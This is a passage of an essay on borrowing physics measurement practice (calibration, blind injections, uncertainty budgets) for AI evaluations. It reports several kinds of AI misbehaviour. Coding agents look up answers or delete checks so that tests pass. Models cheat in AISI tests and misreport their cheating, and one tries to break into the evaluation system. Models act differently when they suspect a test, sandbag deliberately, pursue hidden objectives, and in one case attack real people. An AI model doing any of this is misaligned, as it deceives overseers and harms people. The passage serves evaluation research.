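Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) is a good example of the physicists' method in AI evaluation. Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. Its system stopped any task that exceeded the recommended memory even for a moment, whereas the leaderboard's was more lenient. Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource limits, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same.

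| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | (baseline) |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | About 2 points, within the noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points |

Until resources reached three times the recommended amount, increasing them mostly prevented crashes, many of them in tasks that the model would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the extra resources let the model use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages. Removing the limit therefore corrected an error but also changed the measurand from success with tight resources to success with generous ones. An evaluator has to choose which of these to measure.

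Barlow's questions help interpret the smaller change of about 2 points. Anthropic knows its own settings, so for its own score the comparison is a check that passed. Someone comparing two companies' scores usually doesn't know the settings, so for them the 2 points are an uncertainty on top of the random error. Anthropic recommends scepticism about differences below 3 points unless the settings are documented and match. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. The developers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the limits in version 4.0.

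Faulty test items are another source of error. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench's developers changed 28 tasks, including some in which outdated software or instructions that did not match the grading had caused failures. Snorkel AI compared 14 combinations of model and harness and reports that most scored higher on the corrected version, one by 12.1 points. OpenAI's audit *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken.

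Sometimes evaluators can only bound an error. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models, because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 334 of the 477, its score would be 70.0%. Its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8%, if it failed all the missing 23, to 71.4%, if it solved them all.

Evaluators have less control over the servers that run the model. Many reach it through a provider's public interface, which may respond more slowly when traffic is heavy. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably for this reason, but has not measured by how much. It suggests running tests at several times and on several days. An evaluator comparing two models could also borrow from LEP and alternate between them every hour, rather than testing them on separate days, so that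 a slow afternoon would affect both.

*Elicitation* is evaluators' effort to draw out a model's best performance, for example by choosing a suitable harness. On Snorkel AI's Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.9% with the Terminus 2 harness and 65.8% with Google's own Gemini CLI. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same with both, 65.6% with Terminus 2 and 65.8% with Gemini CLI. No single correction for the harness would suit both models, and with Terminus 2 alone the newer model would appear to be about 8 points worse than the older one.

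These comparisons also cannot show how much better a model might do with an untried harness. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a pass rate alone does not show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks. A score for a dangerous ability is therefore better read as a lower limit than as an estimate with symmetric uncertainty.

### Leaked answers and cheating

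If test items or their answers are in a model's training data, the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. This effect is difficult to measure directly because the evaluator would have to train the model again without those items. A more practical method is to write new items of the same kind and compare the scores, though the new items may be easier or harder.

An agent can also find the answers during the test. CAISI, the NIST centre, calls this *solution contamination*, and it can occur even if the items are newer than the model. Evaluators can measure this kind more easily because they can cut off access to the answers. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, did this with SWE-bench Pro, whose problems come from real software projects and often have published fixes. When Cursor hid the projects' later history and restricted internet access, Claude Opus 4.8 Max's score fell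 from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Cursor had also used an AI agent to review the transcripts, and the agent found that Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. If Cursor had counted all of those as failures, the score would have been about 32%, less than half of what Opus achieved without access to the answers. Opus could evidently solve many of the problems it had looked up. The number of suspicious transcripts is therefore a poor estimate of the error, and repeating the test with the loophole closed gives a better one. Even the fall of 14.1 points may be a slight overestimate, because restricting the internet can also block legitimate uses, such as installing software.

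In a review published in December 2025, CAISI searched its own logs for solution contamination and for *grader gaming*, in which an agent satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task. Human reviewers confirmed each successful case. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but did not properly fix the software, in some cases by removing a check from the code. These passes added about one percentage point to its score. Successful cheating was relatively rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but unsuccessful attempts were much more common.

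*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that every model tested attempted to cheat. The models had to find hidden strings of characters in simulated computer systems. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable, because they did not consistently acknowledge their attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI used an automated monitor to detect cheating and treats its results as lower limits, since the monitor may have missed some cases.

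A configuration error made one of AISI's tasks impossible, which turned it into an accidental null test. No model could complete the task honestly, so any success would have revealed cheating. The model under test ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, and set off a security alert. Evaluators could include a few impossible tasks on purpose, in a secure environment. The deception evaluation could have a similar control, with scenarios in which the shop's assistant has handled the order correctly and has nothing to hide. If the judge flagged honest answers there, some of the 60 flags in the main test might also be wrong.

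Whether cheating is an error depends on what the test is meant to measure. A stolen answer inflates the score in a test of hacking ability, but in a test of honesty the theft may be what the evaluators want to count. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Evaluators still have to find out whether these models also cheat less when nothing suggests that they are being tested.

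### Evaluation awareness

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested this by changing a single line. The experiment used a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with the sentence "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The added line reduced the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, a correction based on the older model would have been far too small for the newer one.

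Models can also behave worse in evaluations than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Because real situations differ from tests in many ways, Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models about the test. Telling them it was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming its true objective and naming a false one both changed the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. An evaluator who assumed that models always behave better when they recognise a test would have corrected these results in the wrong direction.

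Researchers can also try to remove the cues. AISI has built a tool that imitates the surroundings of a deployed model, so that its tests look more like ordinary use. Anthropic instead inhibited an earlier model's internal representations of being evaluated, as described in the system card for that model, Claude Mythos Preview. If behaviour then changes, awareness of being evaluated was probably affecting the result, although the intervention might also disturb something else.

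Many evaluators instead look for signs of suspicion in a model's written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. At that rate, the invented evaluation would have 480 scenarios with voiced suspicion and only 20 without it for comparison. A rate of 12% based on 20 scenarios has a standard error of more than 7 percentage points, and those 20 would probably be unusual in other ways too.

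Voiced suspicion is also an incomplete indicator of awareness, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5's awareness of evaluations was "not always verbalized". The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. Written reasoning may become even less informative, since AISI reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

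The opposite mistake is to assume that suspicion explains a model's behaviour whenever the model mentions it. During an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Discarding every transcript with voiced suspicion would lose this evidence, and the remaining transcripts might still contain suspicion that the model did not voice.

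The evaluators in the invented case therefore have to estimate the effect of test cues from incomplete evidence. Their scenarios represent conversations with real customers, so any honesty caused by the cues is a measurement error. Suppose they judge that the cues lowered the deception rate by between 0 and 6 percentage points, with every value in that range equally plausible. The best correction is the midpoint, 3.0 points. The standard uncertainty of a flat distribution is half the width of the range divided by √3, here 3/√3 = 1.7 points. The correction raises the deception rate to 15.0%, exactly the developer's limit. The evaluators still have to correct for the judge's mistakes and combine the 1.7 points with the other uncertainties.

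This is a Type B evaluation, and the range is a judgement because nobody has measured the effect for this model in these scenarios. Published results hardly narrow the range. If the cues had the same proportional effect as the added sentence had on Fable 5.1, the rate without them would be about 13%. With the effect on Fable 5.2, it would be about 58%. An explicit announcement is probably a stronger cue than an oddly worded customer email, which favours a range near the lower figure but does not determine where it should end. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that the range might even extend below zero. If the evaluators chose −3 to 6 points instead, the correction would be 1.5 points with a standard uncertainty of 2.6, and the corrected rate would be 13.5%.

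The evaluators should therefore publish the uncorrected 12.0%, the range and their reasons for it, so that readers who disagree can substitute their own range. To reduce the 1.7 points, they could rewrite a sample of scenarios to remove the suspected cues and run both versions. The paired difference would replace part of the judgement with a measurement, at least for the cues they had thought to remove.

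## Calibration against known standards

In the hypothetical deception evaluation, the LLM judge flagged 12.0% of the responses, but the evaluators still have to find out how often the judge was wrong. They can check the judge against known values, as physicists check a detector, although the evaluators' known values are less certain than the physicists'.

### Traceability and reference materials

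JCGM defines calibration as a two-step operation. A technician first compares an instrument's readings with known standards, taking account of the uncertainty in both, and then uses the comparison to convert later readings into results. If a balance shows 200.7 g for a 200.0 g reference weight and 300.7 g for a 300.0 g one, the technician can subtract 0.7 g from other readings in that range. A stone with an average reading of 250.7 g then has a mass of 250.0 g.

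The manufacturer of the reference weights had also established their mass by comparing them with better weights. A national institute had compared those better weights with its own standards, which it had linked to the definition of the kilogram. A result with such a history has *metrological traceability*. JCGM's *2.41 metrological traceability* describes the history as a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations, each contributing to the measurement uncertainty". An uncertainty of 0.1 g in the manufacturer's standard carries over to the reference weights and then to the measured mass of the stone, and the technician can't remove it by weighing the stone more often.

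Chemists use *reference materials*, which are stable samples with known properties. For example, NIST sells a blood serum certified to contain 28.8 nanograms of a form of vitamin D per millilitre. A hospital laboratory can analyse the serum as if it came from a patient and compare its result with the certified value. As Possolo, Bruce and Watters explain in *Metrological Traceability*, a NIST certificate gives the uncertainty of the value and an expiry date, and NIST sometimes revises the certificate. In 2019, NIST reissued a 1999 certificate for a sample of cast iron after re-evaluating the uncertainties.

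Traceability does not rule out mistakes. At OPERA, the cable fault appeared after the physicists had calibrated the optical fibre. Such faults are one reason metrologists periodically re-examine the links of a calibration chain.

### Signals planted in a detector

Sometimes no natural reference sample is available. In 2010, nobody had directly detected a gravitational wave, a tiny distortion of space that colliding stars or black holes produce. Physicists at LIGO, a pair of detectors in the United States, therefore made artificial signals by moving the detectors' mirrors. These *hardware injections* test everything from the mirrors to the analysis software.

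A *blind injection* is an artificial signal added to the data without telling the analysts. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves* describes how a few members could add such signals during the 2009–2010 run and record them in a sealed envelope. On 16 September 2010, the detectors registered a strong signal. The analysts estimated that noise would produce one like it about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing a discovery and approved it unanimously. When they opened the envelope in March 2011, they learned that the signal was an injection.

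The analysts had found the signal but placed it in the wrong part of the sky and identified its source as two black holes, when the injection represented a black hole and a neutron star. These errors came from the injection software, which used an outdated model of the wave and had a sign error for one detector. Once the analysts allowed for both faults, they recovered the right values, which shows that a disagreement between an instrument and a standard can come from an error in the standard.

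A planted signal can also mislead analysts years later. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) reanalysed old LIGO data and found an apparent collision of two neutron stars from June 2007. They estimated that noise would produce such a convincing signal only about once in a billion years. They then found a matching artificial signal in the record of the forces applied to one of the mirrors. The public list of injections had omitted it. For the later run, GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections* does give the times of six blind injections and tests. AI evaluators who plant deceptive transcripts in a log need a similar list, or a later analyst may count the transcripts as real incidents.

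### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The usual reference for an LLM judge is a set of human-labelled responses. Suppose a panel in the invented case labels 500 responses from outside the main test and finds 100 deceptive and 400 honest. The judge flags 80 of the 100 deceptive responses, so its *sensitivity* is 0.80. It passes 384 of the 400 honest ones, so its *specificity* is 0.96.

Let θ be the true deception rate, *p* the share of responses that the judge flags, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. The judge flags a fraction *Se* of the deceptive responses and a fraction 1 − *Sp* of the honest ones, so on average

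*p* = θ × *Se* + (1 − θ) × (1 − *Sp*).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*p* + *Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

This is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. In the invented evaluation, it gives (0.12 − 0.04)/0.76, or 10.5%, before any allowance for test cues. That means about 53 of the 500 responses were deceptive, of which the judge flagged 42 and missed 11. It also flagged 18 honest responses, so about 30% of its 60 flags were wrong.

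The correction is only 1.5 points because the missed cases and false alarms partly cancel. They would cancel completely at a true rate of 16.7%. When the behaviour is rare, false alarms outnumber missed cases. If the model deceived in only 0.5% of scenarios, the same judge would still flag about 4.4%.

Even a tiny false-alarm rate can matter in a large test. If OpenAI's monitor wrongly flagged 0.03% of the 54,218 coding tasks for each of GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, about 16 of Astra's 34 flags and 16 of the predecessor's 73 would be false. The real reduction in seriously misaligned actions would then be about 69% instead of 53%.

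The panel labelled a limited number of responses, so the sensitivity and specificity are themselves uncertain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the standard error of the corrected rate. If *s* is the standard error of the flagged rate, and the panel labelled *m*₁ deceptive and *m*₀ honest responses, the result is

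√[*s*² + (1 − θ)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + θ² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁]/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

With the clustered standard error of 2.06 points for *s*, this gives 3.0 points. The 95% interval runs from 4.7% to 16.4%, wider than the 8.0% to 16.0% interval that ignored the judge's errors. Most of the added width comes from dividing by 0.76. The correction removed a known bias, but the interval still includes the developer's 15% limit.

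Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with a judge that had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. A 95% interval calculated from the raw verdicts almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the errors cancelled. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. On real comparisons from Chatbot Arena, it did so between 95% and 99% of the time.

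An obvious objection to the invented calibration is that the panel could have labelled the 500 test responses directly, instead of labelling 500 others to correct the judge's verdicts. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which the judge is worth using. Even if judged responses are free and unlimited, and the judge is equally accurate on responses with and without the behaviour being measured, it must be right at least 85% of the time to give a more precise result than the human labels alone. At a true rate of 10.5%, that threshold rises to about 93%.

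The invented judge barely qualifies, with a variance about 6% lower than the variance of the human labels. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena qualified, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. A judge therefore saves the most labour when evaluators can use one calibration for many tests.

### Prediction-powered inference

Evaluators can often get more from their labels with *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It makes no assumptions about how the judge works. The evaluators take a random sample of responses, measure the judge's average error on it, and subtract this from the flagged rate:

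θ = *p* − average of (judge's verdict − human label),

where a verdict or label of "deceptive" counts as 1 and "honest" as 0.

For example, the panel might label 200 further responses, drawn at random from the same kind of scenario, and find 21 deceptive. If the judge flags 24 of the 200, its average error is 3/200, or 1.5 percentage points, and the corrected rate is again 10.5%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's labels a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how informative they are. With a weight of 0, the result is the human rate in the labelled sample.

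If the judge correctly flagged 17 of the 21 deceptive responses, the methods compare as follows, ignoring clustering:

| Method, using the same 200 labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 2.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.2 points |
| PPI++, with a weight of 0.49 | 1.7 points |

In this case, ordinary prediction-powered inference is no better than ignoring the judge. PPI++ gives the same precision as about 320 human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for large samples the Rogan–Gladen correction is always less precise than prediction-powered inference, unless the judge is perfect.

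The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the share of deceptive responses differs between the labelled set and the test, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the labelled set of 500, 20% of the responses were deceptive, perhaps because the evaluators had looked for extra examples. The judge flagged 96 of the 500, or 19.2%, so its average error was −0.8 points. Prediction-powered inference with this set would move the test's rate in the wrong direction, from 12.0% to 12.8%.

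The labels also have to be independent of the judge. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a poor predictor only makes the method less efficient, but the method is invalid if the predictions depend on the data used for the correction. Evaluators who adjust the judge's prompt until its verdicts match the panel's labels therefore need new labels to measure the judge's errors.

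### How reliable the judges and the labels are

Chen and colleagues tried the methods on Chatbot Arena data with two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. Sensitivity ranged from 0.64 to 0.82 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.74, depending on which models the judge was comparing. In three of the six combinations of judge and models, the 90% intervals from raw verdicts never contained the true rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about as often as they should, with only about 40 to 50 labels. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but they were at least 75 percentage points wide, too wide to be of much use.

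Many researchers report how often a judge agrees with people and then analyse the raw verdicts. Agreement can be misleading when a behaviour is rare. In the invented evaluation, a judge that never flagged anything would agree with people about 89.5% of the time. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons in which there was no real difference. For ratings on a scale, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because a precise judge gives narrow intervals, so even a small bias, such as one towards longer answers, can look like a real difference. For yes-or-no verdicts, false findings became rarer as agreement increased but did not disappear. Arawjo recommends correcting the verdicts in every case, using at least 15 labels on randomly chosen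 responses.

An AI judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. The two judges' majority verdicts matched on only 76% of the questions. Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality, so disagreement is probably less common in ordinary use.

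A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the 50-repeat verdict 95% of the time. Voting reduces the random part of a judge's error but not a consistent bias, such as a preference for the first answer. Voting also changes the judge's sensitivity and specificity, so evaluators should use the same number of votes in the calibration as in the test.

The judge is calibrated against human labels, but people disagree too. Yagubyan cites earlier research in which people comparing generated texts were inconsistent about 20% of the time. Lee and colleagues assume that the labellers have resolved their disagreements, but how they do this can change the result. In the invented calibration, the judge flagged 16 responses that the panel had called honest. If a second panel decided that 8 of these were misleading enough to count as deceptive, sensitivity would become 88/108 and specificity 384/392, and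 the corrected deception rate would rise from 10.5% to 12.5%. The two panels differ on only 8 of 500 labels, and neither result's confidence interval reflects that disagreement.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used a computer program as the reference for checking six AI judges on tasks in which an agent has to use software tools in the right order. On hard tasks, when the judges could not see the correct answer, agreement with the program's scores was 77–82% for all six, regardless of size. Verma and colleagues also compared the program with human reviewers on 120 tasks and found 92.7% agreement. When the judges could see the correct answer, QwQ-32B matched the program best but GPT-OSS-120B matched the human reviewers best, so the choice of reference affected which judge seemed most reliable.

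A traceability chain for measurements of deception also has no unit like the kilogram at its end. Possolo and colleagues point out that ordinary counts have the same difficulty, because the International System of Units does not define the things people count. A technician counting a type of white blood cell needs a standard for recognising one, such as a varied collection of images with a description of the cell's features. The count can be traceable to that standard if the relevant community accepts it.

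A shared set of labelled responses could do the same for deception, but evaluators have not agreed on one. They would also have to decide whether to include borderline cases. NIST certifies the identity of the plant species in a reference material only when it has its highest level of confidence in the identification. A set of equally clear examples of deception would be easy to agree on, but it would make a judge look more accurate than it is on ordinary responses.

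### Using one calibration for several models

Evaluators save the most work if they calibrate a judge once and apply the correction to every model, but this assumes that the judge is equally accurate for all of them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the assumption with two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with a shared calibration put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3 points.

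Mistral Large was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by *J*, its sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, and the correction divides by *J*. *J* was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, although it exaggerated the lead. In mathematics, the values of *J* did not differ significantly, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the models were almost equal. Fiedler therefore treats a difference in *J* as a warning, but does not treat the lack of a difference as proof that a shared correction is safe.

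This matters particularly when a developer retrains a model to behave better. In the invented case, the judge flagged 9.0% of the retrained model's responses. With the old calibration, the corrected rate is 6.6%, down from 10.5% before retraining. But retraining may have taught the model to lie less obviously. If the judge's sensitivity fell from 0.80 to 0.50 as a result, the corrected rate would be 10.9%, and the model would not have improved. The evaluators can find out only by having people label some of the new model's responses, including ones the judge did not flag.

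### Models with planted behaviours

Evaluators can use human labels to check whether a judge recognises deception in a response, but not whether the scenarios would lead a deceptive model to deceive. Physicists test a whole detector with a hardware injection. To test the scenarios, harness and judge together in the same way, evaluators need a model whose behaviour they already know. Researchers can make one by training a model to have a particular flaw. They then test whether other people, or an automated system, can find it.

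Anthropic published an exercise of this kind in 2025, using a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of four teams discovered the objective, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. A detection rate of three in four has a 95% Wilson interval from 30% to 95%, but the fourth team's failure probably had more to do with its limited access than with chance. All the teams examined the same flawed model, so the exercise could not provide a false-alarm rate.

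Later that year, AISI reported an exercise that also included normal models. One team trained some models to deliberately underperform in tests, and another team had to identify them. The second team could not reliably distinguish these models from the normal ones. Some methods that examined the models' internal workings looked promising but produced false alarms.

False alarms matter because serious flaws may be uncommon. An evaluation might flag 16 of 20 models with a planted flaw and 2 of 20 without it. If one in 50 real models has the flaw, then among 1,000 models the evaluation would correctly flag 16 and wrongly flag 98. Because the calibration included only 20 models without the flaw, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%.

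Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model to do one specific thing can make it do so unusually often, while a flaw that arises by accident may appear only in rare circumstances. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration similarly warned that the first real detection might look nothing like its injection. But LIGO's physicists could calculate the shape of the waves from Einstein's theory of gravity. Evaluators have no such theory of what naturally arising deception looks like, so the detection rate for planted flaws is probably best read as an upper limit on the rate for natural ones.

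Evaluators could make the test harder by diluting the behaviour, much as a chemist dilutes a solution. They could send a random 5% of the scenarios to a model trained to deceive and the rest to an honest version. Repeating this at 1% and 20% would show how small a deception rate the evaluation can detect, although it would not make the lies subtler.

### Checking the test for drift

A calibration can go out of date even if the model under test stays the same. Many judges run on a provider's servers, and the provider may update them. Suppose a new version of the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 each. On responses with a true deception rate of 10.5%, it would flag 18.4%, compared with 12.0% for the old version. Someone looking only at the raw rates would conclude that the model had become much more deceptive and now exceeded the developer's limit. Correcting the raw rate with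 the new sensitivity and specificity still gives 10.5%.

Evaluators can obtain the new values by running the updated judge on the 500 responses that the panel has already labelled. Fiedler notes that practitioner guides recommend this whenever the judge changes. Rerunning the judge on these responses requires no new labels, and evaluators can make a paired comparison because both versions judge the same responses.

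Stored responses reveal changes in the judge but not in the harness or the servers. To detect those changes, evaluators can run an unchanged *reference model* through the whole evaluation at regular intervals. If the judge's verdicts on the stored responses are stable but the reference model's deception rate rises by more than chance would explain, something else in the test has probably changed. Evaluators should hold the reference model's weights themselves, since a company can alter or withdraw a model that it hosts.

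A reference model cannot reveal every kind of drift. If the scenarios leak onto the internet, newer models may learn to recognise them, but the reference model's behaviour will stay the same because its training ended before the leak. As with leaked answers, evaluators would need new scenarios to detect this. They will also have to replace the reference model eventually, because an old model may be unable to use a modern harness. Running the old and new reference models side by side for a few rounds would link the later results to the earlier ones, just as comparing two standard weights links the measurements made with each.

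## Uncertainty budgets

The evaluators in the invented case now have several figures for the uncertainty of their deception rate. One comes from the choice of scenarios, others from the judge's mistakes, and another from cues that may have revealed the test. Physicists combine such figures in an *uncertainty budget*, a table that lists every known source of uncertainty with its size and its effect on the result, and gives the combined total.

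### The GUM method

The standard method comes from JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), usually called the GUM, whose first version appeared in 1993. An analysis begins with a *measurement model*, a formula that gives the measurand in terms of quantities the analyst can measure or look up. For the volume of a metal cylinder, the model is

*V* = π*Ld*²/4,

where *L* is the length and *d* the diameter. Each of these inputs needs an estimate and a standard uncertainty.

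Suppose the cylinder is 100 mm long and 20 mm across. A technician measures the length many times and calculates from the scatter that the average has a standard uncertainty of 0.10 mm. This is a Type A evaluation. For the diameter, the technician relies on the calliper's certificate, which gives an uncertainty of 0.15 mm at three standard deviations, so the standard uncertainty is 0.05 mm. This is a Type B evaluation. The GUM then treats both figures alike. A Type B figure isn't necessarily less reliable, since a standard deviation calculated from only ten readings is itself uncertain by about 24%.

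The *sensitivity coefficient* of an input is the change in the result per unit change in that input, or mathematically, a partial derivative. An extra millimetre of length would add 314 mm³ to the volume, and an extra millimetre of diameter would add about 3,142 mm³. Multiplying each coefficient by the uncertainty of its input gives contributions of 31 mm³ from the length and 157 mm³ from the diameter. The diameter contributes more even though the technician knows it more precisely. If the two errors are independent, they combine *in quadrature*, as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives √(31² + 157²) = 160 mm³.

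Errors are not always independent, so the general formula for the combined uncertainty *u* has a second part:

*u*² = Σ *c*ᵢ²*u*ᵢ² + 2 Σ *c*ᵢ*c*ⱼ*r*ᵢⱼ*u*ᵢ*u*ⱼ.

Here *c*ᵢ is the sensitivity coefficient of input *i*, *u*ᵢ is its standard uncertainty, and *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors of inputs *i* and *j*. The second sum, the *covariance term*, runs over every pair of inputs. For example, a technician might calibrate ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm, and connect them in series. Simple quadrature gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm for the total resistance. The correct figure is 1.0 ohm, because an error in the standard makes all ten values too high or all too low.

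The formula treats the measurement model as a straight line near the estimated values. If the model curves too much for that approximation to work, the analyst can use a *Monte Carlo* calculation, which draws thousands of random values for the inputs and calculates the result for each.

NIST's *SOP 29* (2019), a laboratory procedure in eight steps, has the analyst convert every component into a standard uncertainty in the units of the final result, so that the lines of the budget can be compared directly. Often only a few of them matter. Bokulich and Parker, in *Understanding Data Uncertainty*, give a budget for the length of a piece of string, with eight sources and a combined uncertainty of 4.2 mm. The three largest sources are that the string may not lie quite straight (3.0 mm), that it may stretch or shrink (2.0 mm), and that its ends are frayed (2.0 mm). The other five, including the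 manufacture of the tape measure, contribute 0.5 mm or less each. Removing all five would lower the total only to 4.1 mm, so a better tape would not be worth buying.

### A budget from particle physics

The muon is a heavier relative of the electron and behaves like a tiny magnet. Its *magnetic anomaly* is the fraction, slightly over 0.1%, by which its magnetism exceeds the value in the simplest quantum theory. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2025) reports a measurement of this quantity at Fermilab. The team sent muons around a magnetic ring and measured how fast their magnetic axes turned relative to their direction of travel. They divided this frequency by that of protons in the same field, which indicates the field's strength, and multiplied the ratio by two known constants. Because the calculation only multiplies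 and divides, an error of one part per billion (ppb) in any of these quantities changes the result by 1 ppb.

Their budget for the data from 2020 to 2023 is as follows, with the two constants combined into one line:

| Source | Correction (ppb) | Standard uncertainty (ppb) |
|---|---|---|
| Muon frequency, random error | | 114 |
| Muon frequency, systematic error | | 30 |
| Electric fields in the ring | 347 | 27 |
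| Vertical motion of the muons | 175 | 9 |
| Uneven coverage by the detectors | −33 | 15 |
| Slower muons decaying sooner | 26 | 27 |
| Muons lost from the ring | 0 | 2 |
| Mapping and tracking the magnetic field | | 34 |
| Calibrating the field probes | | 34 |
| Brief fields from the injection magnets | −37 | 22 |
| Fields from vibrating plates | −21 | 20 |
| Physical constants | | 22 |
| **Total** | **572** | **139** |

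The corrections for the injection magnets and the plates are negative, but they raise the result because they apply to the field, which is in the denominator. Together the corrections are about four times the final uncertainty. If the physicists had left them out, the error bar would have been centred on the wrong value, even if its size had been calculated perfectly.

The physicists divided the data into four sets. The random uncertainty of each set was between about 180 and 280 ppb, and pooling the sets reduced it to 114 ppb. The systematic uncertainty was about 76 ppb in each set, and pooling did not reduce it because nearly all of the systematic errors were common to the four sets. Four independent errors of that size would have averaged down to about 38 ppb.

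More work on an uncertainty budget can also increase the total. Aguillard and colleagues compared their field calibration with two other kinds of probe. One differed by 1.7 standard deviations, and the other gave inconsistent results at first but agreed well later. They added 25 ppb to the calibration line of the budget, which helped raise the field's systematic uncertainty from the previously published 38 ppb to 48 ppb. They also found three mistakes or omissions in their earlier analyses, including a wrong sign. Correcting these moved one earlier result by 98 ppb, more than the 78 ppb they now give as its systematic uncertainty.

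Physicists sometimes add an effect to an uncertainty budget before it is large enough to matter. *Atmospheric Newtonian noise in torsion-balance measurements of the gravitational constant G* (Mohanta and Shikano, 2026) calculates how density changes in the surrounding air, which exerts a small gravitational pull, affect measurements of G. The effect is smaller than present uncertainties but could become important when experiments approach a precision of one part per million.

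### Judges and prompts as sources of uncertainty

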